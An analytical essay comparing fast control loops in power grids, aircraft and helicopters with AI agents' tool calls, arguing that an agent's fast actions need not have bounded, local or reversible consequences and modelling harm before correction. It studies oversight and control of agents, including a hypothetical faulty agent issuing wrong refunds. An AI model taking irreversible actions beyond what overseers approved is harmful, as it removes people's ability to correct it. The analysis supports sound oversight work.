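# Whether Fast Actions by AI Agents Have Bounded Consequences, as Fast Control Loops in Physical Plants Do

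## How layered control divides fast and slow decisions, and the argument about AI agents

Feedback control keeps a machine or process near a target by measuring it and acting on the difference. A thermostat does this for a room, and cruise control for a car. Power grids, aircraft and chemical works stack several such controllers in an arrangement engineers call layered control. Fast controllers at the bottom make many small corrections without anyone watching each one, and slower controllers at the top, often people, set the targets for the fast ones.

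AI agents are programs in which an AI model carries out a task by operating other software. They also act fast, often with nobody watching each step, so layered control looks like a ready-made way to supervise them. Whether it fits depends on what a single fast action can do before someone corrects it.

### A feedback loop, and the grid as an example

Control engineers call the process under control the plant, whether or not it is a factory. The controller uses an actuator, such as a valve or an aircraft's control surface, to move the plant towards a target, or setpoint. In *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, Skogestad (2023) defines control as actively using the inputs to counteract disturbances, so that the outputs stay close to their setpoints. Without disturbances, one fixed valve setting would be enough. Some controllers use feedforward, which responds to a measured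 disturbance before it has caused an error. Only feedback can stabilize a plant that is unstable on its own, and Skogestad adds that feedback works much better than feedforward when the model of the plant is inaccurate.

The running example here is an electricity transmission grid, which cannot store electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. The frequency of the current, 50 hertz in continental Europe, falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. Swissgrid (2024), the operator of the Swiss transmission grid, describes an unforecast thunderstorm that darkens the sky, so that people across a whole region switch on their lights and demand jumps. In control terms, the plant is the interconnected grid, the actuators are the valves and gates that feed its turbines, and the target is 50 hertz.

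In primary control, the first layer, generators across Europe raise or lower their output in direct response to the grid's frequency, without waiting for an instruction. The response begins within seconds, according to ACER, the European Union's energy regulator, which warns that a frequency deviation can lead to blackouts if nothing corrects it quickly. Swissgrid puts the response at thirty seconds after the deviation, and the power company Vattenfall specifies that the whole reserve must be available by then.

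Primary control stops the frequency from drifting further but does not bring it back to 50 hertz. Each generator adds power in proportion to the deviation, so if the deviation vanished, the extra power would too, and the shortage would return. Secondary control brings the frequency back. Swissgrid does this by automatically signaling power plants in Switzerland to change their target output. APG, the Austrian grid operator, requires secondary reserve within five minutes and activates it only in the area where the imbalance arose. This frees the primary reserve, which the whole continent shares, for the next disturbance.

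If the imbalance lasts 15 minutes, operators in Swissgrid's control rooms manually switch to tertiary control and instruct individual power plants to feed in more or less, as Swissgrid's *Grid stability* explains. European operators also trade these reserves across borders, and their *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops* gives delivery limits of 5 minutes for automatic reserves and 12.5 minutes for manual reserves. UCTE's *Policy 1* (2009), a rulebook of the continent's grid operators, already described secondary control replacing primary control over minutes, and tertiary control then replacing secondary control by rescheduling generation.

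Scheduling is the layer above these controls. One day ahead, power plants and electricity traders send Swissgrid their planned transactions, and operators check that the sum balances. The parties can still adjust the schedules until shortly before delivery, and even during it. Deciding who will produce how much for whom therefore takes hours, involves many people and leaves time for revision, while the response to a thunderstorm is automatic and takes seconds.

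An inner loop is a fast feedback loop that corrects small deviations from a target. An outer loop is slower, can be automatic or human, and sets the inner loop's target. For example, a generator's own response to frequency is an inner loop, and the signal that shifts its output target is part of an outer loop. The terms are relative, so secondary control is the outer loop for the generator but an inner loop for the operator in the control room.

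### Why the loops run at different speeds

If an outer loop changes its command before the inner loop has carried out the previous one, it reacts to errors that are already disappearing and overcorrects. The plant then swings back and forth, and engineers say the loops are "fighting". Designers prevent this by timescale separation, which means making each loop run several times faster than the loop that commands it. They can then design the outer loop as though the inner loop carries out every command at once, and tune each loop without working out the behaviour of all the others.

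Skogestad works out how much faster the inner loop has to be in the simplest case. Let the inner loop approach a new target smoothly, with a time constant $\tau_2$ (a measure of how sluggish it is). If the outer loop moves the inner target to $y_{2s}$, the plant stands after a time $t$ at

$$y_2(t) = \left(1 - e^{-t/\tau_2}\right) y_{2s}.$$

After a step change in its input, a first-order process covers 63.2% of the distance to its new steady value in one time constant, 86.5% in two, 95% in three and 98.2% in four. For practical purposes, the response is complete after four time constants.

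A different calculation gives the same number. Let the outer loop have the time constant $\tau_1$. The way the two loops settle together depends on the roots of

$$\tau_1 \tau_2 s^2 + \tau_1 s + 1 = 0,$$

and complex roots mean that the plant oscillates. The roots are real only if $\tau_1^2 \geq 4\tau_1\tau_2$, which is to say only if $\tau_1/\tau_2 \geq 4$.

Skogestad's rule of thumb is that the inner loop should be at least 4 times faster than the outer loop, and preferably 10 times. At a ratio of about 3 or less, the loops start to interact and resonate. The margin above 4 allows for changes in the plant that can reduce the ratio by slowing the inner loop or speeding up the outer one. *On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) gives a similar range for general practice, with the inner loop 3 to 10 times faster. A larger ratio makes the upper layers slower, and the delay grows with each added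 layer. If the fastest layer needs thirty seconds and each layer above it is ten times slower, the third layer responds in fifty minutes.

The grid follows the rule only roughly. Going from 30 seconds to 5 minutes is a factor of 10, but going from 5 minutes to 12.5 or 15 minutes is a factor of 2.5 or 3. However, these figures are delivery deadlines, not time constants, and tertiary control is an occasional instruction from an operator, so the calculation about oscillation does not apply to it directly.

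Aircraft control is divided in the same way. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes a slow decision layer that picks the destination, a planning layer that turns the destination into a trajectory, and a fast feedback layer that holds the aircraft to the trajectory by moving its control surfaces. The planning layer sends the feedback layer a reference trajectory and receives the tracking error. The feedback layer has so little time for each correction that it must use a simple, rigid rule. Designers choose that rule beforehand, using sophisticated and intensive computation.

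In layered control, each layer receives very little information about what happens below it. *Hierarchical Control*, a chapter in an online textbook on artificial intelligence, describes the layers beneath any given layer as its "virtual body", which takes commands and returns sensations. In the chapter's example of a delivery robot, the top layer holds a list of places to visit and passes down the coordinates of the next one, with a limit of 200 steps for getting there. The middle layer steers around obstacles with a single whisker sensor and reports only whether the robot has arrived. The top layer receives no information about the obstacles, and it doesn't need any if the robot only has to turn left when it touches something.

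### Speed against accuracy

Layering is also justified because one controller can rarely be both fast and accurate with fixed resources. In *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied this trade-off using the example of a mountain biker's nervous system. A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few thick fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which carry more information but more slowly. The vestibular nerve, which carries signals about head movement from the inner ear, has about 20,000 fibres averaging 3 micrometres across, and it drives a reflex that steadies the eyes in about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million fibres averaging 0.6 micrometres, and correction by sight takes about 100 milliseconds. Because of this difference, a hand moving from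 side to side in front of a still head begins to blur at one or two swings a second, while a still hand stays sharp when the head shakes much faster.

The trade-off has a formula. Take a controller with a total delay $T$ that can carry $R$ bits of information per time step. Its worst-case error, for each unit of disturbance, is at least

$$\max(0, T) + \frac{1}{2^R - 1}.$$

The left-hand term is the error from delay, and the right-hand term is the error from imprecision, which is 1 with one bit per step, 1/7 with three bits and 1/31 with five. Advance warning counts as negative delay. A rider sees a bend in the trail well before reaching it, so a controller's slowness adds no error there, and its budget is best used for accuracy. A bump gives no warning until the wheel hits it, so every millisecond of delay adds error, and the budget is best used for speed.

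When a fast reflex layer handles the bumps and a slow planning layer handles the bends, the lower bound on the combined error is

$$\left(T_\ell + T_i + \frac{1}{2^{R_\ell} - 1}\right)\varepsilon + \frac{1}{2^{R_h} - 1}.$$

Here $T_\ell$ and $R_\ell$ are the reflex layer's signalling delay and rate, $T_i$ is the body's other internal delay, $R_h$ is the planning layer's rate, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the largest bump relative to the largest bend. The effects of the reflex layer's lateness and crudeness are both multiplied by $\varepsilon$ in the total. A crude fast layer is acceptable because the disturbances it handles are small.

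Nakahira and colleagues tested the separation with a driving game, in which people steered along a scrolling trail while a motor jolted the wheel to simulate bumps. They compared the error when bumps and bends occurred together to the sum of the errors when each occurred alone. The two did not differ significantly. Their correlation was 0.57, which is moderate support because it accounts for about a third of the variance. The errors add up this way only when bumps and bends are independent and small enough for each layer to handle its own. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) describes the same kind of layering in the immune system, and finds a similar gain from combining fast and slow components in computer memory management.

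### AI agents

An AI agent also runs in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps towards a goal instead of following a script. The model plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. Each action is a tool call, a request to outside software to do something such as run a command, write a file or send a payment. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, according to OpenAI's explanation of its coding agent, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

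In OpenAI's description of the cycle, the software around the model sends it the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software runs any requested tool call, adds the output to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call.

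In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photograph, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and files the claim in the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

The parts of an AI agent's setup correspond, at least in theory, to those of a control loop. The task is the target, the tools are the actuators, and the output of each tool call is the measurement. The files, accounts and websites the agent can access are the plant. The person who set the task acts as the outer loop.

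People can also step into the inner loop through approval gates, where an agent must wait for a person or a separate check before it acts. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has read-only permission by default and must ask before it changes code or systems, though users can grant standing permission for routine tasks. In some of Anthropic's other products, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent might read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. Repeated approval requests wear people down, and some stop paying attention to them. Anthropic therefore added Plan Mode to Claude Code, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before anything happens and can still interrupt later. In control terms, Plan Mode moves the person from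 approving each movement of the actuator to approving the target and the route.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use these controls. The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, after which that threshold fell somewhat. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. When business customers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

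The 87% and the 67% are Anthropic's estimates about its own products. Claude itself sorted the customers' tool calls by complexity and human involvement, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. Still, the direction of the difference is plausible. As the number of steps grows, people stop approving each one and instead set the goal, watch, and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic approves of this, because it thinks people can oversee agents effectively without approving every action, as long as they are in a position to intervene when it matters.

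### The argument in premises

A grid operator could agree with that view, since nobody in the control room approves a primary response either. The argument against relying on the grid's example has three premises about plants and one about agents.

1. Fast loops in engineered plants make small, local and reversible corrections.
2. Slower layers, often with people in them, make the consequential choices.
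3. That is why nobody needs to approve each fast action.
4. An AI agent's fast actions need not be small, local or reversible.
5. So speed alone is no ground for leaving them unapproved.

The adjectives in premise 1 have concrete meanings on the grid. A correction is small because designers fix in advance how much of a generator's range the fast loop may command, a limit engineers call the loop's authority. It is local because a generator changes only its own output, and reversible because the generator withdraws the extra power as the frequency recovers. Together, these properties give the correction bounded consequences, meaning a known limit on the harm it can do before someone or something corrects it and on the harm that remains afterwards. A generator's primary response can only raise or lower its power, but an agent can choose among all the tools its user has connected, and a tool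 that sends money takes about as long to call as one that lists files.

The words "that is why" in premise 3 matter because there is a rival explanation. Power plants all over a continent have to complete a correction within thirty seconds, which leaves no time for approval, so perhaps nobody approves it simply because nobody could. If that were the whole reason, the same exemption might apply to an agent that makes hundreds of calls in a turn. But the lack of time explains only why nobody approves the action. It gives no assurance that the action is safe, and an engineer who could neither approve a fast action nor limit its damage would have good reason not to automate it. People also do approve the grid's fast actions in a sense, since engineers choose the rule beforehand and it then stays fixed. An agent's user approves a goal beforehand, and sometimes a plan, from which the model works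 out the actions as it goes.

The argument rules out only one reason for letting AI agents act without approval, that other automatic systems act fast without approval and do no harm. It does not follow that a person should approve every tool call. A call that only reads a file may need no approval, for the same reason that a generator's correction needs none.

Premise 2 is the least contentious, and the grid's day-ahead schedules and the choice of an aircraft's destination already illustrate it. Premises 1, 3 and 4 need testing. Premise 1 generalises about plants and would need narrower wording if some plants have fast automatic systems that make large or lasting changes. Premise 3 holds only if it is acceptable to leave fast loops unattended because their consequences are bounded, and not merely because time is short. Premise 4 is a claim about what can happen, so a single clear case would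 establish it. How much the conclusion matters in practice depends on how often agents take such actions and how far their developers can limit or undo the effects.

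## What it means for an action to have bounded consequences

According to the first premise, the fast corrections in engineered plants are small, local and reversible. Those three words cover five separate properties: how far an action moves the system, whether its effect grows afterwards, whether the effect fades on its own or lasts until somebody removes it, how many machines or people it affects, and whether the party that acted can undo it.

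A well-designed fast loop usually does well on all five properties, so engineers rarely need to distinguish them. Each case in the table does badly on one property and is more or less harmless on the other four.

| Property | What it measures | A case that is bad on this property only |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How far one action moves the system | A kettle heats a litre of water by 80 degrees, and the water cools again on its own |
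| Growth | Whether the effect gets bigger after the action ends | A faint hum from a microphone near its own loudspeaker builds into a squeal, until someone moves the microphone |
| Persistence | How long the effect lasts if nobody does anything | A light stays on until someone flips the switch |
| Reach | How many people, machines or accounts the effect touches | The failure of one power link shifts the frequency of a continent's grid by less than a thousandth |
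| Undoing | Whether the party that acted can restore the earlier state | A pianist practising alone plays a wrong note, which dies away in a second but which nobody can take back |

The easiest properties to confuse are whether an effect lasts and whether it can be undone. A light left on stays on until someone turns it off, whereas a wrong note fades but can't be undone. The distinction matters for AI agents because few effects of their actions fade on their own. A file that an agent has overwritten stays overwritten unless someone restores it, which requires a copy.

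*Frequency Measurement Requirements and Usage*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes the real failure behind the power link in the table. The link was exporting 1,000 megawatts from France to Great Britain when it failed. This left the continent with too much power, and its frequency settled 43 millihertz higher. Instruments as far apart as Portugal and Croatia recorded the rise. A generator's corrections spread in the same way, because everyone connected to the grid shares its frequency and receives a tiny part of the effect. These corrections are local only in the sense that each works through one actuator. They are safe because they are small and slower control layers soon replace them.

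### How far a short push can move a plant

In a continuous plant, such as a tank, a turbine or a grid, the state cannot go from one value to another without passing through the values between. If the input has a limit, the state usually has a top speed as well, at least over the range in which the plant normally runs. Call that speed $M$. An action that lasts for a time $T$ then moves the state $x$ by no more than

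$$|x(T) - x(0)| \leq M\,T.$$

Halving the duration halves the limit.

The grid shows how this works in numbers. The spinning generators store energy, and engineers describe the amount with the inertia constant $H$, the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the generators' full rated power $S$. At the normal frequency $f_0$ the stored energy is therefore $HS$. Kinetic energy goes with the square of speed, so at a frequency $f$ it is

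$$E = HS\left(\frac{f}{f_0}\right)^2.$$

The stored energy changes at a rate equal to the difference between generation and consumption. Write that difference as a fraction $\Delta P$ of the rated power. Differentiating $E$ for a frequency close to $f_0$ gives $(2HS/f_0)\,df/dt = \Delta P\,S$, and so

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2H}.$$

This is a form of the swing equation. With $f_0$ = 50 hertz, $H$ = 4 seconds and an imbalance of 1%, the frequency changes at 0.0625 hertz per second. In a tenth of a second, it changes by about 6 millihertz, or roughly one part in 8,000.

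Measurements suggest that the example is cautious. In an analysis of serious disturbances on the continental grid, ENTSO-E found that a 20% imbalance came with a frequency change of 0.5 to 1 hertz per second. The equation gives 1.25 with $H$ = 4, and would match the measured range with an inertia constant between 5 and 10 seconds. When the British link failed, the frequency rose at 10 to 17 millihertz per second, which at $H$ = 4 corresponds to an imbalance of less than 0.3%.

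The limit $MT$ holds only if the limit on the input holds, and somebody has to set that input limit. Finland's largest nuclear unit, Olkiluoto 3, could leave the Nordic grid 1,600 megawatts short if it shut down suddenly. A protection scheme automatically disconnects 300 megawatts of consumption at the same moment. Fingrid's *Requirements for minimum inertia in the Nordic power system* (2025) explains that the shortage is then at most 1,300 megawatts.

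Also, $MT$ limits only how far the state moves during the action. What happens afterwards depends on the kind of system.

### Systems that forget, accumulate or jump

Take an oven whose temperature follows its heating setting with a time constant of 60 seconds. Let $x$ be the temperature above its resting value and $u$ the heating, both as a share of their full range. Then

$$\tau\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u, \qquad \tau = 60\ \text{s}.$$

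The term $-x$ pulls the temperature back towards rest, more strongly the further away it is, so the effects of past actions fade. If someone turns the heating up by 10% for one second, the temperature rises by $0.1\,(1 - e^{-1/60})$, which is about 0.17% of its range. Four minutes later, less than a fiftieth of that rise remains.

A tank with an inlet and no outlet has nothing to pull its level back to where it started. If the tank initially fills at the same speed as the oven heats, its level obeys $dx/dt = u/60$, with time in seconds. A 10% input for one second raises the level by 0.17%, and up to that point the tank's record is almost identical to the oven's. An hour later, the oven is back at rest, but the tank's level is still 0.17% higher.

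The gap between the oven and the tank grows when the push is repeated. If each gets the same one-second push once a minute for an hour, the oven never rises above about 0.26%, because it loses most of each push before the next one arrives, while the tank reaches 10%. If the input stays at 10%, the oven levels off at 10% and the tank overflows in ten minutes. In a system that accumulates, bounding the effect requires limiting or draining the total as well as limiting each push.

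Without control, the grid's frequency accumulates the effects of power imbalances. The swing equation contains no term that pulls the frequency back, so it drifts for as long as an imbalance lasts. Primary control adds that term by making generators add power in proportion to the deviation. In simplified form the equation becomes $dx/dt = u - kx$, which is the oven's equation with a time constant of $1/k$, so the effects of past imbalances fade. A plant may therefore be harmless only because of the control loop around it, and would stop being harmless if the loop failed.

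Unstable plants do worse than accumulate, because a deviation drives further deviation. In such a plant $dx/dt = ax$ with $a$ positive, so any displacement grows exponentially. If it doubles every five seconds, it is 4,096 times larger after a minute. The limit $MT$ still holds for the push, but it is a poor guide to the outcome unless a feedback loop acts in time.

In a system that jumps, the state changes from $x$ to a new value without passing through the values between:

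$$x^{+} = g(x),$$

where $x^+$ is the state just after the action. There is no speed $M$ here, and the duration $T$ does not appear at all. Deleting a folder in a hundredth of a second removes as much as deleting it in ten seconds. Of course, a jump can be small, such as a change to one letter in a document. But the size comes entirely from $g$, so the shortness of the action tells an overseer nothing about it.

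Deleting a file and sending a payment are both jumps, and they are hard to undo for different reasons. Deletion leaves the same empty place whatever the file contained, so the contents cannot be calculated from the new state and can only be recovered from a copy made earlier. A payment of amount $a$ changes two account balances from $(p, q)$ to $(p - a, q + a)$. The reverse transfer is easy to calculate, but the payer cannot make it, because someone else controls the account that now holds the money.

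*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly after an agent's tool call, and uses them to sort tool calls into classes of reversibility. The earlier state must have been recorded in full, the party that acted must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting the only copy of a file fails the first condition, a payment typically fails the second, and an email to a customer fails the third, even if the sender later deletes it from the server.

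In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, one way to train an agent to avoid side effects is to penalise it for making states unreachable, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) recounts. This suggests defining an action that takes the state from $x$ to $x^+$ as reversible for a given party if that party can get from $x^+$ back to $x$ with the actions it has. For example, a bank may be able to reverse a transfer that its customer cannot.

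Whether an action can be undone also depends on when the party tries. Waghmare and Sufi tested simple undo procedures on a small database and found that removing a table an agent had created could also remove a row that someone else had added since, even though the database then looked exactly as it did before the agent acted. A reversible action can therefore become irreversible without anyone noticing. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a similar effect within a single task, where an early irreversible action can narrow the corrections available later, so its harm includes everything that follows from it.

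Not every action that fails these tests is serious. A compensable action cannot be undone exactly but can be compensated for at a known cost, as when a company refunds a wrongly charged fee and apologizes. Waghmare and Sufi caution that such an action can still cause serious harm, because people may suffer before the compensation arrives. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a safety check for agents, lists payments, bookings and changes to customer records as cases where one mistaken call can have irreversible consequences.

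### The exact form of "forgets"

Control theorists have a precise condition for systems that forget, called input-to-state stability. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, considers a continuous system $dx/dt = f(x,u)$ that rests at zero when nothing pushes it. The system is input-to-state stable if, for every starting state $x_0$ and every input $u$,

$$|x(t)| \leq \beta(|x_0|, t) + \gamma(\|u\|_\infty).$$

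Here $|x(t)|$ is the distance from rest at time $t$, and $\|u\|_\infty$ is the largest value the input has reached. The function $\beta$ bounds the effect of the starting state. It is larger for a system that starts further from rest, and it shrinks to zero as time passes. The function $\gamma$ bounds the effect of the input. It is zero when there is no input and increases with the input's largest value. Over time, the limit on the distance from rest therefore comes to depend only on the largest input.

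For the oven, $\beta$ is $e^{-t/60}|x_0|$ and $\gamma$ is simply the largest input, so that

$$|x(t)| \leq e^{-t/60}\,|x_0| + \|u\|_\infty.$$

With a 10% push, the formula guarantees that the temperature never rises more than 10% above rest. A one-second push actually raised it by only 0.17%. The bound is loose because the definition uses only the input's peak size, not its duration. Applying the formula again from the moment the push ends accounts for the short duration. The starting state is then 0.17% above rest and the input is zero, so the bound shrinks to zero over time.

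The tank fails the condition. With no input, its level stays where it is, so no function $\beta$ that shrinks to zero can bound it.

Returning to rest without a push is necessary, but it is not sufficient. Sontag gives the example

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\arctan(x) + u.$$

With no input, this system returns to zero from any starting point. But its restoring pull is an arctangent, which is never more than about 1.57, so a constant input of 2 exceeds the pull by at least 0.43 per unit of time and the state grows without bound. Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, makes a similar point about inputs that fade. If a linear system is stable without input, its state returns to rest as the input fades. Nonlinear systems that are stable without input may not do this, but input-to-state stable ones always do.

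The electricity grid's ability to correct its frequency is also limited, because its primary reserve is finite. ENTSO-E's reference case for continental Europe is an incident of 3,000 megawatts. Primary control can contain a disturbance of about that size, but a much larger one could use up the reserve and leave the frequency falling. Any claim that a fast loop has bounded consequences should therefore include the range of disturbances it covers.

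A weaker condition, integral input-to-state stability, adds up the effect of the input over time instead of taking its largest value:

$$\alpha(|x(t)|) \leq \beta(|x_0|, t) + \int_0^t \gamma(|u(s)|)\,ds.$$

The function $\alpha$ also starts at zero and increases with distance from rest. Sontag's arctangent system meets this condition. A strong but brief push adds little to the integral, so the condition matches the intuition that a brief action has little effect. It still requires the system to return to rest by itself, so the tank fails this condition too.

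Input-to-state stability also helps explain why engineers can build controllers in layers. Sontag shows that a chain of input-to-state stable systems, each driving the next, is itself input-to-state stable. The small-gain theorem extends this result to systems that drive each other in a loop, as long as the effects that travel round the loop are weak enough. An engineer can therefore check the parts separately and draw a conclusion about the whole, but the guarantee no longer holds if one part accumulates its input over time.

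Sontag's definition covers only continuous systems, which excludes jumps. Theorists have extended the idea to systems that also receive sudden impulses, so a system with jumps can in principle meet the condition. Deleting a file still fails it, because every version of the condition requires the state to return when left alone, and the contents of a deleted file do not return.

### Harm before someone corrects the fault

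A simple formula adds the harm before correction to the harm that remains afterwards:

$$D = c\,r\,(T_d + T_s) + R.$$

Here $D$ is the total harm from a fault, $c$ is the repairable harm from each action, and $r$ is the number of actions per second. $T_d$ is the time until someone notices the fault, and $T_s$ is the further time needed to stop the actions. $R$ is the irreparable harm. To avoid double counting, $c$ should include the disruption and the cost of repair, and $R$ only the loss that remains after repairs.

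Suppose a faulty agent refunds the wrong customers twice a second. Someone notices after ten minutes and needs another minute to stop it, by which time it has sent 1,320 refunds. If reclaiming each one takes €5 of staff time, the first term is €6,600. If each refund is €20 and one customer in ten never returns the money, $R$ is €2,640, and the total is €9,240. If someone had noticed after one minute, the agent would have sent 240 wrong refunds and the total would have been €1,680. $R$ would also have been smaller, because the number of unrecoverable refunds depends on how long the fault runs.

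The formula gives different answers for plants and for agents when the speed $r$ goes up. In a continuous plant, a controller that acts ten times as often holds each action for a tenth as long, so each action moves the state a tenth as far. If harm is proportional to the distance moved, then $c = M/r$, and the first term becomes

$$\frac{M}{r}\,r\,(T_d + T_s) = M\,(T_d + T_s).$$

Engineers can speed up a physical plant's inner control loop without increasing the harm it can do in a given time. A 1% imbalance on the grid moves the frequency by 62.5 millihertz in a second, whether the controller makes one decision in that second or a hundred. A faster loop usually shortens $T_d$ as well, because it measures the result of each action before taking the next. By contrast, when an agent sends refunds, each one does the same harm however quickly it follows the last, so an agent that works ten times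 as fast does ten times the damage before anyone stops it.

If the harm comes from one jump, the formula reduces to $c + R$. A single wrong payment of a million euros does all its damage before anyone notices, so a better alarm helps only by improving the odds of getting the money back. Reducing the loss itself requires a check before the payment or a limit on its amount. *Cordon* (2026), which proposes handling an agent's work as a transaction, describes the same trade-off among existing safeguards. Late checks can examine more of what the agent did but may be unable to prevent an irreversible effect.

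The formula also assumes that harm does not grow by itself. If each wrong action keeps spreading at a rate $g$, for example because other programs copy a false record, the first term becomes

$$c\,r\,\frac{e^{g(T_d+T_s)} - 1}{g}.$$

If the doubling time is one minute, then for the eleven minutes of the refund example that is about 270 times the original term. The estimate is then so sensitive to $T_d$ that it hardly counts as a bound.

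Paul Scharre defines a similar measure, damage potential, in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Damage potential is the damage a failing autonomous system could do before a human operator could correct it. For a weapon, this depends on the hazard of the task, the time from failure to correction, the speed of attacks, the amount of ammunition and the area the weapon can cover.

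Scharre compares weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours and attacks any radar it finds over a wide area. Even if both had the same warhead and the same fault in recognising targets, the Harpy would be more dangerous, because it has more time and space in which to find something it should not attack. Either weapon can hit only one wrong target, but a hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out. Scharre argues that if the drone had to ask a person to approve each target, its damage potential would fall to roughly that of the HARM.

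Ammunition has no place in the formula for $D$, and it should have one. If the system can take at most $N$ actions before it runs out, then

$$D = c\,\min\big(r\,(T_d + T_s),\, N\big) + R.$$

A spending limit on an agent's account bounds damage in the same way that running out of ammunition does for a weapon. Unlike a short $T_d$, it holds even if nobody is watching. However, Scharre's measure covers damage only up to the moment of correction and has no separate term for $R$. That makes sense for weapons, where nearly all the damage is permanent, but people can partly repair the effects of many agent actions.

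Scharre also multiplies by the number of identical systems in use. A software flaw in one is probably present in all of them, so they may fail together. By contrast, thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at the same time. Companies that run many copies of one AI model have reason to count all the copies when they estimate $D$, since the copies may share a weakness.

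In practice $T_d$ is often the largest and least certain part. Scharre, following the sociologist Charles Perrow, describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where automatic safety systems acted within the first 13 seconds. One of them, a pressure-release valve, opened as it should but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. Operators were present and trying to help the whole time, but they took two hours and 20 minutes to discover this, and a third of the water in the core escaped. A limit on consequences that relies on someone noticing a problem therefore depends on the instruments working. Scharre also calls the chance to grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic an illusion of control.

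### What "local" means

The economist Herbert Simon made the idea of a local effect precise in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the components within each part interact strongly but the parts interact only weakly with each other. Over a short time, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others, while over a long time it depends on them only through totals or averages.

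Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within a room are nearly equal, though the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures. For the same reason, an upper layer of control can work with very little information from the layers below.

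A calculation with two rooms shows what this does for oversight. Let heat flow between them at a rate $\varepsilon$ per hour for each degree of difference. If the temperatures are $a$ and $b$, then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\varepsilon(a - b), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \varepsilon(a - b),$$

and the difference shrinks as $e^{-2\varepsilon t}$. Suppose a faulty heater makes one room 10 degrees too warm and then switches off. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the other room is only a tenth of a degree warmer an hour later, so someone who notices within the hour has a problem in one room. With $\varepsilon$ = 1, as if someone had taken out the wall, the other room is more than 4 degrees warmer by then.

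Simon thought that social systems were usually nearly decomposable too. People deal more with others in their own department than with people in other departments, so department boundaries act like walls. He explained this by the fact that people can carry on only one conversation at a time, and so can deal closely with only a few others. Exceptions include mass communication, through which a person can address any number of people, and consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy.

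An AI agent can easily breach these walls. *Cordon* lists reading private data, running commands, editing files and sending messages as things the same agent may do, and a call to another company's system takes about as long as a change to a file on the user's own computer. An operator can also run many copies of an agent at once, so the limit of one conversation at a time does not apply. If only the speed of the call mattered, no walls would be left, and near-decomposability would give no reason to call an agent's actions local.

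However, the effect of a call also depends on what receives it. An email reaches another company in a second, but if a person has to read it and decide what to do, an hour may pass before anything else changes. That delay limits how quickly the effect spreads, much as a physical barrier would. If the recipient is another agent or a program that acts on messages automatically, the effect can continue into the second organisation without that delay. Similarly, a note in a private folder affects nobody else, while a change to shared code may start an automatic process that installs it on thousands of machines.

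Weak links may also fail to limit an action's consequences, because a small effect passed through a weak link can grow in a nonlinear system. *Simon on complexity* (2013), an essay on how Simon's thinking developed, notes that the 1962 paper left out nonlinearity, which casts doubt on whether anyone can separate the influences of connected parts. For example, one click on a malicious link in a message may open a whole network to an attacker.

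For oversight, an action is local if its effects take longer to cross a boundary that matters than somebody needs to notice and stop them, which is $T_d + T_s$. The overheated room passes this test if someone checks the thermometers every few hours, because the heat takes days to spread. Grid frequency fails because a disturbance spreads across the continent in seconds, and operators depend on limits to its size instead. Two uses of the same tool can also get different results. An email to a person who will read it tomorrow may pass if the sender can recall it tonight, but an identical email to an automated ordering system probably fails because the system will act on it before anyone sees it.

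## How physical plants keep fast actions small, and when they fail to

The machine itself partly limits a fast loop, because heavy things take time to move and drag slows them down. Engineers also restrict how far and how fast an actuator may move. Both limits work together in helicopters, which are hard to hold steady by hand. Most large ones need constant small automatic corrections.

### Small and fast, large and slow

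*Aviation Electrician's Mate 3&2*, a US Navy training manual, describes the automatic flight controls of a naval helicopter. The inner loop stabilises the helicopter with fast actuators that can move the flight controls through 10% of their range. Two channels share this authority, 5% each. If the crew switches one channel off, the electronics double the strength of the other channel's response, so the correction for a small gust stays about the same. But the remaining channel still cannot command more than 5%, so it reaches its limit sooner in a large gust.

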